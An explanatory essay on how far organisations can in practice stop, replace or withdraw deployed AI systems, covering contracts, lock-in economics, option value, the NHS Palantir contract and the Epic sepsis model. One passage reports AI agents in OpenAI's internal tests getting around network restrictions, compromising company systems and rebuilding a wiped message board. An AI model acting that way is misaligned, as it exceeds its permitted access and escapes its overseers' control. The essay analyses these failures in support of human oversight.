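# Operational reversibility of AI deployments: contracts, opacity, dependency and the practical ability to stop

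## What it means to be able to stop an AI system

Operational reversibility is the ability of an organisation to stop, replace or withdraw a deployed AI system and carry on its work by other means. Most organisations that use AI already have some right to stop. They can cancel a subscription, revoke an access key, or tell staff to go back to the old procedure. But that right may be of little use if the people who knew the old procedure have left, other programs depend on the system's output, or the only copy of the settings is on the supplier's computers.

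The phrase "operational reversibility" has no settled meaning. One search of preprints and one of the web in late 2026 found no work that applies it to whole deployments, though such work may exist. There are some related uses. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the individual actions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software) into five classes, R0 to R4, according to what someone could restore or compensate for afterwards. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) presents a theory on a much larger scale, about how organisations and armies lose control of decisions they have handed to machines. Operational reversibility falls between these two scales and concerns one system in one organisation's work.

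### Who holds the switch

An AI system usually involves several parties. The provider develops it or supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses it in its own work. Between them there is often an integrator, which builds the provider's model into the software the deployer uses, and a cloud host, which owns the computers. A regulator may have the power to forbid the use or order a stop. One company can fill several of these roles. But an insurer that buys a claims tool from a software firm may have no contract with the company whose model the tool runs on, and may not know which company that is.

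Who can stop a model, and how easily, depends a lot on where it runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers, and the deployer reaches it over a network. Stopping looks easy in that case, since the deployer only has to stop sending requests. But the provider can also change the version, retire it, or cut the deployer off. A deployer can instead run a model itself, from its own copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). Nobody outside can then withdraw the model remotely, and an old version keeps working as long as the hardware does, but the deployer has to find and stop every copy itself.

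Hosting a model domestically doesn't remove dependence either. Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?* that such a model may still rely on chips, software tools or updates from elsewhere, and that a domestic provider is not necessarily easier to leave than a foreign one. The paper reviews the debate over "AI sovereignty", or who controls the AI that a country or institution uses, and draws on 72 works from several fields, including digital sovereignty and research on how organisations absorb new knowledge.

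### Four different acts

People say "switch it off" about four acts that need quite different preparation.

Suspension is a temporary stop. It may cover one function, one site or everything, and the system stays in place so that it can be restarted. Above all, suspension needs a fallback, meaning the people, procedure or other system that does the work in the meantime. The fallback only has to last as long as the suspension, so a team working overtime may be enough for a week.

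Switching supplier keeps the work automated but moves it to another system. The overtime team is no help here, and the labour is mostly technical. For an essential service leaving its cloud provider, Tran lists applications to rewrite for a different interface, large datasets to move, identity and monitoring services to replace, fine-tuned components to rebuild, and staff to retrain. *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) adds the configurations, prompt libraries and guardrails tuned over months of use. It warns that customers can discover too late that the provider holds most of the knowledge needed for the move.

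Withdrawing an AI system permanently means ending its use with no plan to bring it back. The organisation then needs a fallback that it can use for years, and it has to remove the system from every process that came to rely on it. The decision to withdraw can be made by people above those who use the system, as with the removal of Anthropic's Claude from the US military in 2026.

Switching off an AI system affects only what happens next, so undoing its past effects is a separate task. In examples from *Can You Undo It?*, readers may still remember a public message after it is deleted, and restoring a file from a saved copy can erase a colleague's later work. An organisation might stop a faulty claims system within an hour and still have six months of wrong decisions to find and correct.

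An organisation that is good at one of these acts may not be good at the others. For example, a hospital that rehearses suspending its AI system every quarter may not know how to change supplier.

### Nominal and practical reversibility

Nominal reversibility is a right or a technical function that permits stopping the system, whether or not anyone could use it in practice. A termination clause provides it, as does a stop button in an administrator's console. Practical reversibility is the ability to stop the system soon enough to matter, at a bearable cost, while the work continues.

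Practical reversibility depends on the deployment and the moment, not only on the software. A retailer may be able to do without its stock-ordering system in February but not in December. Tran makes the same point about alternatives in general, which are feasible only relative to a specified decision, an acceptable level of service, the resources available and a time horizon. An organisation has to specify these before it can determine whether it can turn a system off.

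Human checks on a system can also be nominal. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* warns about military and infrastructure settings where AI recommendations set the tempo and the menu of options, so that human review becomes "nominal rather than determinative". For software operations, it proposes measuring the share of actions that AI tools start and how often people override them. The paper is theoretical and offers these as predictions. A low override rate would be ambiguous, since a very good system would also produce one.

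### What a real stop needs

Stopping an AI system in practice depends on several conditions. Someone has to notice that something is wrong and trace the problem to the AI system, rather than to the data, the staff or bad luck. A person with the authority to stop the system has to hear about the problem and decide to act. The switch has to reach every instance, including any that a regional office set up on its own. A fallback has to take over the work. If any of these conditions is not met, the right to stop the system is only nominal.

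A chain of conditions like this can be much less reliable than any single condition in it. If each of the five holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). The delays also add up, so a switch that acts in a second is of little use if people first spend three months arguing about whether there is a problem.

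Events at OpenAI in 2026 show two of the conditions failing, at a developer with far more technical staff than most deployers have. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions between May and July, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, so they noticed the problem about two months before they traced it. OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped the message board they had set up on it. This left the cause in place, and the agents built another board within days of the tests restarting.

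Tran illustrates authority and fallback with two hypothetical hospitals. In the first, an oversight committee can order a suspension, but the hospital has no safe way to do the work without the system. In the second, moving to a different system would be technically straightforward, but nobody has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. Both hospitals are stuck, and would remain so if the first spent money on a stronger committee and the second on better software.

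Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as people's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They separate technical control (whether anyone can in fact stop the system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). Their definition covers much of the chain but has no counterpart to the fallback. That seems reasonable for a laboratory pausing a training run, where the main loss is time, but it is a real gap for a hospital, and they apply their questions to hospitals and factories as well. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do consider human dependence among the reasons for doubting a simple off switch, along with distributed systems and the difficulty of detection, though their subject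 is civilisational catastrophe.

### What a stop costs

An invented example shows how much the fallback matters. An insurer uses an AI system to settle claims. The system has begun to make errors that cause €40,000 of harm a day, and repairing it will take 30 days. Stopping it during the repair avoids €1.2 million of harm.

Suppose the insurer has nothing ready. Claims pile up for 10 days, costing €100,000 a day in penalties, emergency work and lost customers. Then a temporary team takes over, and the remaining 20 days cost €10,000 each. The stop costs €1 million plus €200,000, exactly the €1.2 million of harm it avoids, so stopping is no better or worse than continuing. Now suppose the AI system, its errors and the contract are the same, but the temporary team can start after one day. The stop then costs €100,000 plus 29 times €10,000, or €390,000, and stopping is clearly right.

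In symbols, let *h* be the daily harm from continuing, *T* the length of the stop in days, *F* the days before the fallback works, *g* the daily cost without a fallback and *r* the daily cost with one. Stopping pays when

*hT* > *gF* + *r*(*T* − *F*),

and it breaks even when *F* = *T*(*h* − *r*)/(*g* − *r*). With the insurer's figures that is 30 × 30,000/90,000, or 10 days. Every day of delay in getting the fallback going adds €90,000 to the bill.

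The example so far assumes the insurer knows the harm is real, but usually it would only suspect this. If the harm is real with probability *p*, stopping avoids *p* times €1.2 million on average. The last column of the table gives the *p* at which stopping breaks even.

| Fallback works after | Cost of the 30-day stop | Net gain if the harm is real | Break-even probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
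| 1 day | €390,000 | €810,000 | 32.5% |
| 5 days | €750,000 | €450,000 | 62.5% |
| 10 days | €1,200,000 | €0 | 100% |
| 15 days | €1,650,000 | −€450,000 | none |

An insurer that can have a fallback ready in a day can justify stopping an AI system if there is a one-in-three chance that it is doing harm, but an insurer that needs ten days has to be certain, and even then it gains nothing by stopping. Poor preparation therefore makes stopping more expensive and also raises the standard of proof that managers will want before they order it, and the harm continues while they wait for the evidence.

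The example also treats all the costs as if they fell on one party, which they rarely do in real cases. The insurer bears the cost of the backlog, but wrong settlements harm claimants. If only a quarter of that harm comes back to the insurer, as complaints and compensation, stopping saves it €300,000 but costs it €390,000, even with the good fallback. An insurer that considered only its own finances would keep the system running. This is one argument for making suspension a legal duty, as the European Union's AI Act does in some cases.

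### Older work on correcting course

Much of this draws on three bodies of work from the 1970s and 1980s, each of which applies to AI deployments less well than people who cite it tend to assume.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described a "dilemma of control". Early in the life of a technology, people can change it but do not yet know what harm it will do, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design and use were easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the smog. Change becomes harder because technologies come to depend on one another, a condition he called entrenchment, so that changing one means changing many.

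Collingridge thought trying to improve forecasts was hopeless and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and repair it at little expense. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, raises a good objection. Being able to correct course costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires the forecast of future mistakes that Collingridge had ruled out. If the insurer expects to need a stop like this one about once in ten years, a fallback that is always ready is worth up to €81,000 a year to it (a tenth of €810,000), but it can't calculate that figure without estimating how often it will need to stop.

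Croy answers that prediction comes by degrees. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Most deployers of AI are surely closer to the 1990 case, since they can learn from other people's incidents. The second misfit concerns Collingridge's warning signs for inflexible technology. According to Genus and Stirling, these included long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, and he advised choosing options with low fixed costs when the cost of correction was unknown. Those signs suit nuclear power and the space shuttle, which were among his cases. A customer who subscribes to a hosted model sees none of them, so the subscription would pass his test on the first day and still become entrenched as connections to it accumulate.

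*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, early chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the best, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily shift it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the mechanism. Buyers arrive in random order and choose technology A or B, with half leaning towards each. A buyer who leans towards B gets *a* + *sn*<sub>A</sub> from A and *b* + *sn*<sub>B</sub> from B, where *b* is larger than *a*, the *n*'s count earlier adopters, and *s* is the gain from each one. That buyer picks B until A's lead in adopters passes (*b* − *a*)/*s*. Beyond that point even buyers who lean towards B choose A, so A's lead keeps growing and B gets no more customers.

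A single deployer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost so much that it stays even though a better option exists. Its switching cost is what it must spend or lose in the move. Arthur's model doesn't include switching costs, because each buyer chooses once and never tries to leave. But his result adds a reason an exit can fail that is outside the deployer's control. A deployer with a fair contract, clean data and a practised team might still find no other supplier in the market worth switching to.

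The economics of keeping options open started with land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs is, in important cases, itself a reason to restrict a development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. A tract of land can be developed irreversibly in either period, and the true benefits become known at the start of the second. Someone who waits until then to choose can expect E[max(preserve, develop)], the average of the better choice in each case, while someone who commits to the later choice in advance can expect only max(E[preserve], E[develop]), the better of the two averages. Waiting to choose never has a lower expected value than committing in advance, and the difference is the option value,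 which doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Figures from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrate this. Preserving a forest for good brings 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and clearing it later brings 140 either way. If both outcomes are equally likely (an assumption made here for round numbers), deciding today to preserve the forest for good is worth 190 on average. Waiting to learn its value, then preserving it if it is very valuable and clearing it if not, is worth 230 on average, so the option value is 40.

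Fisher states that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and still has a choice to make. A deployer therefore gains little from preserving an exit if it never checks how its system performs, or from good monitoring if it could not stop using the system. The option value is also not always large. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

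### What counts as evidence that an organisation can stop

Tran applies the idea to AI as "retained option value", an institution's practical ability to change course after it has committed resources. Tran treats a tested export or migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as observable evidence of this ability, and a list of alternative vendors or a contractual right to terminate as "weaker evidence". This ranking makes sense given the chain of conditions, because a termination right concerns authority and a vendor list concerns what might replace the system. Neither shows that anyone would notice a problem, that the switch reaches every copy, or that work would continue without the system.

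The ranking is an argument, and nobody has yet measured whether organisations with tested exports leave faster or more cheaply than those with only a contract clause. Tran's own comparison of national indicators leaves workable exit largely unmeasured. The review also warns against inferring too much from an actual departure, since an institution may drop a supplier over a price rise or a budget cut without having learned anything about the system. The better kinds of evidence also cost money to produce, because staff, interfaces and fallbacks have to be kept ready, which may reduce efficiency in the short term.

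Rosenbacke and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and ask organisations to name the person who holds it, give the date it took effect, and publish a number that outsiders can check. They would accept an honest statement that nothing has been stopped yet. By that standard, most of what a deployer can show when it signs a contract is still a claim.

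## Contract terms that make leaving slow or expensive

Before a system has done any work, its contract fixes much of the cost of stopping it. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example has a three-year contract for its claims system, starting on 1 January 2025, at €2 million a year. The contract then renews for a year at a time unless either side gives notice at least 90 days before the current term ends. On 15 October 2027 the insurer discovers the errors and wants to stop.

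The insurer can stop using the system that afternoon, since an ordinary contract for a hosted service doesn't oblige the customer to send requests. But its bills, its data and its move to a replacement depend on clauses that its lawyers agreed to almost three years earlier.

### When the contract can end

The insurer has missed the 2 October notice deadline by 13 days, so the contract will renew on 1 January 2028 and run to the end of that year. Without automatic renewal, an insurer that forgot the date would lose its claims system on New Year's Eve. But here, missing the deadline will cost the insurer another €2 million, and an AI system can start making errors in any month, including after the deadline has passed.

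A right of termination for convenience would let the insurer leave early without giving a reason. With 60 days' notice, it could be out by 14 December. Suppliers often charge a fee for using this right. If the fee equals everything the customer would have paid to the end of the term, leaving early saves the customer no money.

Without a right to terminate without cause, an insurer that uses AI to process claims has to show that the supplier broke the contract before it can leave early, which can be hard with AI. Suppliers commonly promise that a service will be available, say 99.9 per cent of the time, but avoid promising that its output will be correct. A system that answers every request within a second but gets one claim in ten wrong may therefore comply fully with the contract. Even when there is a breach, the supplier usually has a period to fix it, often 30 days, before the customer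 can leave. A customer can ask for a termination right that depends on a measured error rate, but the two sides have to agree in advance who measures it and on which claims.

Long notice periods are less of a problem than they seem, because the customer can stop using the system immediately and only has to keep paying until the notice period ends. They also help a customer that is changing suppliers, because the old supplier has to keep the service running in the meantime. For cloud services in the European Union, statute now limits the notice a supplier can demand. The customer has more trouble when finding a replacement takes longer than the notice period, because it then has to start looking well before it formally decides to leave.

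### Ceasing to use and ceasing to pay

Between 15 October 2027 and the end of 2028, the insurer will pay about €2.4 million for a system it has switched off. A minimum-spend clause has the same effect where the price depends on usage. The customer promises to buy, for example, €2 million of processing a year in return for a discount, and owes the full amount even if it sends no requests.

This isn't a good reason to keep a harmful system running. The insurer owes the €2.4 million either way, so the fee belongs on neither side of the comparison between stopping and continuing. What the commitment does is take away a saving. If the insurer instead paid a fee of *f* for each day of use, with no minimum, stopping would pay when

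(*h* + *f*)*T* > *gF* + *r*(*T* − *F*),

with the other symbols as before. At €5,000 a day, a 30-day stop would save €150,000 in fees. The insurer could then afford to wait nearly 12 days for its fallback before stopping ceased to be worthwhile, instead of 10.

Committed fees are a bigger obstacle when the insurer wants to change supplier, because it has to pay for two systems at once. A rival that charges €1.5 million a year saves the insurer nothing if it still owes the €2 million. A public body with a fixed annual budget may be unable to pay for both and have to wait until the term ends. People also find it hard to ignore money they have already committed, and the manager who signed the contract may not want to explain a year of fees for an unused system.

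The contract can also end before the replacement is ready. Suppose the insurer had given notice in time and the contract ended on 31 December 2027, but the replacement wouldn't be ready until March. The supplier could shut off a hosted service as soon as the contract ended. Unless the insurer had a right to a transition period, it would have to pay whatever the supplier asked for three more months of service.

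### What the customer can take away

Contracts usually separate what each side brought from what the supplier made for the customer. The insurer keeps its claims data, and the supplier keeps its general software. The ownership clause determines who owns what the supplier made for the insurer, such as custom screens, connections to other systems and fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned model is a general model trained further on examples of a particular job, in this case the insurer's past claims.

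Owning a fine-tuned model may be of little use to the insurer after it leaves the provider. Common methods of fine-tuning store the changes as a small extra file, which works only with the model it modifies. If that model belongs to the provider and runs only on the provider's computers, the insurer can't use the file elsewhere. If the provider used a model with freely available weights, the insurer can run the model with the file itself or ask another company to do it.

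The training examples are much easier to move than the model, because the insurer can use the same past claims and corrected answers to tune another supplier's model. A customer with limited bargaining power may therefore do better to insist on getting the examples, including any that the supplier's staff cleaned or labelled, than on owning the model.

Export clauses set out what the customer can copy out and in what format. The insurer will want at least its own data, its prompts and its logs. The data should be easy to retrieve if it comes in a format that other software can read. The prompts, which are the standing instructions its staff wrote for the model, are text that someone can copy in an afternoon, though adapting them to another model afterwards is technical work. The logs are the easiest to forget. They record what the system received, what it answered and, in good logs, which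 version answered.

The insurer needs those logs to find and correct the wrong settlements already made. If the provider deletes its logs 30 days after the contract ends, and nobody has exported them, the insurer may never find out which claimants it underpaid. The insurer should therefore copy the logs on the first day, probably before it sends any notice. A right to export "customer data" may not cover logs, since the provider's software produced them, so the clause should name them explicitly.

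### Transition help, step-in rights and escrow

Transition help is the supplier's duty to assist with the move and to keep the service running for a while after termination, so that the insurer has time to move. Its value depends on how long it lasts, what it costs and whether the supplier must cooperate with a competitor. If the contract leaves the price to be agreed later, the two sides will negotiate it when the insurer is least able to refuse.

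Step-in rights let the customer, or someone it appoints, take over the running of a service in an emergency. They come from outsourcing, where a customer could send its own managers into a failing call centre. They make sense for AI if the system runs on equipment the customer could operate and the customer has people who know how. It is hard to see how a customer could take over a hosted model that serves thousands of other customers from the same computers. Step-in rights also exist to keep a service going when the supplier can't, so they offer little to a customer that wants the service to stop.

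Escrow has a similar limit. A third party holds a copy of the software and releases it to the customer if a specified event occurs, typically the supplier's insolvency. An insurer that leaves by choice does not trigger a release. Even after a release, the source code is not enough to run an AI system. The customer also needs the weights, the configuration, a licence to use them all, suitable hardware and engineers. Providers of the most valuable models have strong reason to refuse to deposit the weights.

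Step-in rights and escrow therefore protect against losing the supplier, and customers who count them as exit rights are likely to be disappointed.

### How much a supplier can charge a customer that finds it hard to leave

A high switching cost also lets the supplier charge more to customers who stay. Economists call this hold-up. One side has made investments that are worth little outside the relationship, and the other side exploits that.

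Let the present supplier charge *p* a year and a rival charge *q* for an equally good system. Leaving costs *S*, once, and the customer needs the system for *T* more years. Staying costs *pT*, and leaving costs *qT* + *S*. Staying is cheaper as long as

*p* − *q* < *S*/*T*.

If switching costs *S* and *T* years remain, the supplier can charge up to *S*/*T* a year more than a rival before the customer would save money by leaving. With a switching cost of €12 million and four years remaining, that is €3 million a year. If the rival charges €5 million a year, the present supplier can charge almost €8 million and keep the customer.

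The figure is €6 million a year with two years remaining and €12 million with one. The total is always *S*, so a customer that needs the system for only a short time can face a very high annual premium.

The formula omits interest. At 5 per cent a year, with fees due at the end of each year, the premium rises from €3 million to about €3.4 million, because the customer would pay the switching cost now and receive the savings later. The formula also assumes that the supplier is free to set a new price, which is usually true at renewal but not in the middle of a fixed-price term. Finally, it assumes that both systems are equally good, that both sides know *S*, and that the supplier has all the bargaining power. *S*/*T* is best read as a ceiling, because a supplier has to guess at *S* in practice and loses the customer if it guesses too high. It may also charge less than it could to protect its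 reputation. A rival can contribute to the cost of moving, and if it pays €4 million of the €12 million, the premium falls to €2 million a year.

Because locked-in customers are valuable, suppliers compete to win them with early discounts, which may make up for what the customers lose later. This can work for a buyer who considers the whole life of the contract. It works less well when one manager takes credit for the discount and a successor pays the premium, and it doesn't help a customer that wants to leave because the system is doing harm.

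The formula also works with harm in place of price. Suppose the two systems cost the same, but the present one causes €2 million a year more harm than its rival. If the insurer bears the full cost of that harm, it still saves money by staying, because €2 million is less than the €3 million threshold. If it bears only a quarter of the cost, as in the earlier example, moving saves it money only when the extra harm to claimants exceeds €12 million a year. Exit terms that cut *S* from €12 million to €4 million would lower that threshold to €4 million a year.

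Public figures for *S* are scarce. In a 2026 IBM survey, 71 per cent of respondents said that switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. This suggests that worry about lock-in is common, but it doesn't give a value for *S*. Respondents were stating an expectation, so they may have overestimated or underestimated the difficulty, and "difficult" could refer to the contract, the technical work or the retraining of staff. IBM also sells AI products and stands to gain when companies worry about depending on a competitor.

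### The NHS Federated Data Platform

England's National Health Service has a contract that contains many of these terms, and in 2026 the government had to decide whether to leave it. The contract is for the NHS Federated Data Platform, a layer of software above the separate record systems of hospitals and regional health bodies. The platform gives their staff a combined view of the data for work such as scheduling operations, as Powell (2026) explains in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing. It is a data platform with AI capability rather than a single model, and the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament in August that this capability comes through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform.

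In November 2023 NHS England, the body that runs the service, awarded the contract to a consortium led by the American software company Palantir. The deal is worth up to £330 million over seven years, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). According to its *Contract explainer*, NHS England committed to only three years from March 2024, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one again, to March 2031 at the latest.

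MPs and journalists refer to a "break clause" in March 2027. Powell points out that this is the option not to extend the contract after the first three years. NHS England's chief data officer told MPs in June 2026 that NHS England would have to give the supplier about three months' notice, by December, if it was not extending.

Under the usual split of ownership, Palantir keeps the rights in Foundry, the existing product underneath the platform, and NHS England owns what it commissions, including products that the NHS built and the Canonical Data Model, a shared scheme for organising the data. Palantir may not use NHS data to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. If the NHS leaves, it keeps its data, data model and designs, but needs other software to run them on.

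### The measures against lock-in and their critics

NHS England lists five measures against lock-in: a short committed term, separation from core record systems, the right to export and migrate data, skills in its own workforce, and openness to other vendors. These measures address different problems.

Separation from core systems is probably the most useful of these protections in an emergency. Patient record systems remain the primary clinical record, so a hospital that lost the platform would still have its patients' notes. It would lose the planning tools and need another way to schedule operations. The contract allows data to be exported at any time and has terms for migrating data and services to another supplier or back to the NHS. These terms specify who must cooperate but not how long the work would take.

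NHS staff develop and maintain many of the national products, which should reduce dependence on Palantir's engineers, but only their general data engineering skills, not their knowledge of Foundry, would transfer easily to another platform. Other vendors can develop and share applications for the platform through a "Solution Exchange". This widens the choice of applications but doesn't create a second platform, and every useful application that runs only on the existing one makes it more expensive to leave.

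Critics in Parliament were unconvinced. The MP Martin Wrigley opened a debate in April 2026 by saying that the NHS could still correct "a series of mistakes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In June the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* (2026), which lists vendor lock-in among four barriers to digital government and finds the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers. The committee urged ministers to use the 2027 break and either build a replacement in-house or find another British provider (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). It also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026 (Computer Weekly, *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*). The Health and Social Care Committee then called for an alternative in time for spring (Morning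 Star, *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*).

NHS England pointed to rights in the contract, while the committees asked whether anyone had prepared to use them. One MP asked directly whether the government had assessed public bodies' ability to move data away from Palantir without disruption or excessive cost. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) replied on 5 June by describing the contract's exit schedule, but did not mention any assessment. It said that another supplier could "in principle" provide equivalent functions, and that a procurement and a safe move would take planning, time and resources.

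In October the government agreed to develop a strategy against lock-in across the public sector, but neither committed to using the break nor ruled it out, according to *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) from the Science and Technology Committee (the same committee under a shorter name).

The disruption from leaving depends on how much good the platform does, which the two sides also dispute. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Palantir* (2026), another written answer from June, says the platform has helped more than 100,000 additional patients to have procedures and that 168 hospital trusts have signed up. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the contract, cites freedom of information requests showing that 29 trusts supposedly benefiting from the system had never used it. Switching it off would change nothing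 on the wards at those 29 trusts, but NHS England remains committed to paying the supplier.

### The decision of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend the contract by two years and end it in 2029. Formal procurement of a successor will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, Stan reports. The procurement will favour open standards, and foreign firms may bid.

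Ministers reviewing the deal had concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026). *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report that the review found it impractical to replace the software within four months, roughly the time left before March 2027.

That finding is plausible. If a procurement takes 18 months, NHS England had to start one by September 2025, when the contract was only a year and a half old, to have a replacement ready for March 2027. Even that leaves no time for the move itself. By the time NHS England had to give notice, it had been too late for a clean switch for over a year.

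But the NHS may not have needed a replacement by March. *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) points to Schedule 8.5 of the contract, which requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of assistance after termination to keep the service going. Hegarty speaks for Foxglove, which campaigns against the contract, and calls the four-month argument "nonsense". The group seems to be right on this point, because 24 months of assistance from March 2027 could last until March 2029, when the extension ends. The table compares the routes, using the government's estimate of 18 months. It assumes that the government would have started procurement in January 2027 if it had declined the extension, and that the same assistance will be available in 2029.

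| | Decline the extension; procurement starts January 2027 | Extend; procurement starts July 2027 | Extend; procurement starts December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract ends | March 2027 | March 2029 | March 2029 |
| Procurement finishes | July 2028 | January 2029 | June 2029 |
| Time to move before the contract ends | none | about 2 months | none |
| Time to move before 24 months of assistance ends | about 8 months | about 26 months | about 21 months |

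The extension gives the NHS more time overall only if it too relies on assistance after the contract ends. Without that assistance, a new supplier would have at most about two months to take over, half the period that the ministerial review reportedly thought too short. With the assistance, Palantir could still be running parts of the platform in early 2031, close to the end of the original seven years.

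There are reasonable arguments for extending anyway. January 2027 would have been an early start for a procurement that nobody had specified, and eight months is not long to move a service that so many hospitals have signed up to. An ordinary extension also lets the customer keep developing the service, whereas assistance after termination tends to preserve it as it is. Jon Hoeksma, a health technology analyst whom Colbert and Chowdhury interviewed, thought removing Palantir would take significant work "beginning now".

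The government announced an end date for the FDP contract and two more years of business for Palantir in the same statement, which makes the mixed reactions understandable. Among the contract's opponents, Good Law Project called the announcement a victory and a "climbdown", while Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, wrote that it looked "disturbingly" like the lock-in that Foxglove had warned about. Stan quotes a Palantir spokesperson calling it good news for patients and the NHS.

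A team led by Imperial College London is evaluating the platform independently and should finish its last report in 2029, but the government had to decide whether to extend the contract before March 2027. Under Fisher's condition, waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something and still has a choice to make. Unless interim findings come out early enough, the government will write the specification for the next platform, and perhaps sign the contract, without the main study of this one. A committed term that ended after the evaluation would have avoided this, but it would have bound the government to an unproven system for longer. Timing the evaluation to report in 2026 would have been a better remedy.

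Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid for the next contract. If it does, the NHS would avoid switching costs by choosing it again. By the hold-up formula, a rival of equal quality would therefore have to be cheaper by more than *S*/*T* a year to offer better value overall. If, purely for illustration, moving cost £40 million and the next contract lasted five years, the rival would have to undercut Palantir by more than £8 million a year. Officials could leave switching costs out of the comparison to give newcomers a fairer chance, but the NHS would still have to pay those costs if it switched. The costed exit plan that the committee asked for would show how large they are.

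## How opacity prevents a justified decision to stop

A deployer with generous exit terms still needs a reason to use them, and it often lacks the information to find one. Opacity is this lack of information about how a system works, which version is running, or where it is in use.

In the earlier example, an insurer with a fallback ready in a day could justify suspending its claims system if the probability of harm was above 32.5 per cent. Suppose a few odd complaints lead its managers to put that probability at 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, to justify suspending the system they need evidence that is at least 4.3 times as likely to appear if it is faulty as if it is sound. An audit of a few hundred claims might provide it. If the fallback takes five days, the threshold is 62.5 per cent and the evidence has to be 15 times as likely. An insurer that can't get such evidence is right, given what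 it knows, to leave the system running, even if the system is faulty.

Four kinds of opacity can block access to the evidence needed to justify stopping an AI deployment, and they prevent different necessary conditions for a real stop from being met.

| Kind of opacity | What the deployer can't find out | What fails when it needs to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | How the system calculates its output, because the supplier won't say | Nobody can check a suspected error, so the person with authority has no firm ground for a decision |
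| Technical inscrutability | Why a particular output arose, which the developer may not know either | Staff can't trace a bad result to the system rather than to the data or bad luck |
| Version opacity | Whether the provider has changed a hosted model | Staff don't notice that their earlier tests no longer apply |
| Inventory opacity | Which purchased products contain AI | The switch misses some copies |

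A supplier can end trade secrecy by handing over its code and data, but this doesn't end technical inscrutability. People who read the billions of numbers in a large language model can seldom work out why it refused a particular claim. The model will give a plausible explanation if asked, but this may not describe what caused the refusal.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and often kills. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

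About three years later, in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published what they described as the first independent validation. They used records of roughly 38,500 hospitalisations at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 to check how well the model's scores predicted which patients developed sepsis. They left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

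The Michigan team measured the discrimination of Epic's sepsis model by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases. It raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, and only 12 per cent of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

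Much of the gap arose because each side defined success differently. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician acted, as Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model built that way can do well by detecting signs that a doctor is already worried. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that later work at the university found Epic's model did respond to whether patients had received tests or treatments.

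Epic replied that the hospital had set a low threshold and hadn't tuned the model, and that its customers' administrators could see the full formula. If so, trade secrecy explains less of this case than people usually assume. The model's complexity also explains little, because it was a form of regression, essentially a weighted sum. A hospital statistician who read the list of inputs would have found antibiotics on it, and might have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or picking up clinicians' existing suspicion of it. Most hospitals lacked a test of the model on their own patients with a sound definition of sepsis.

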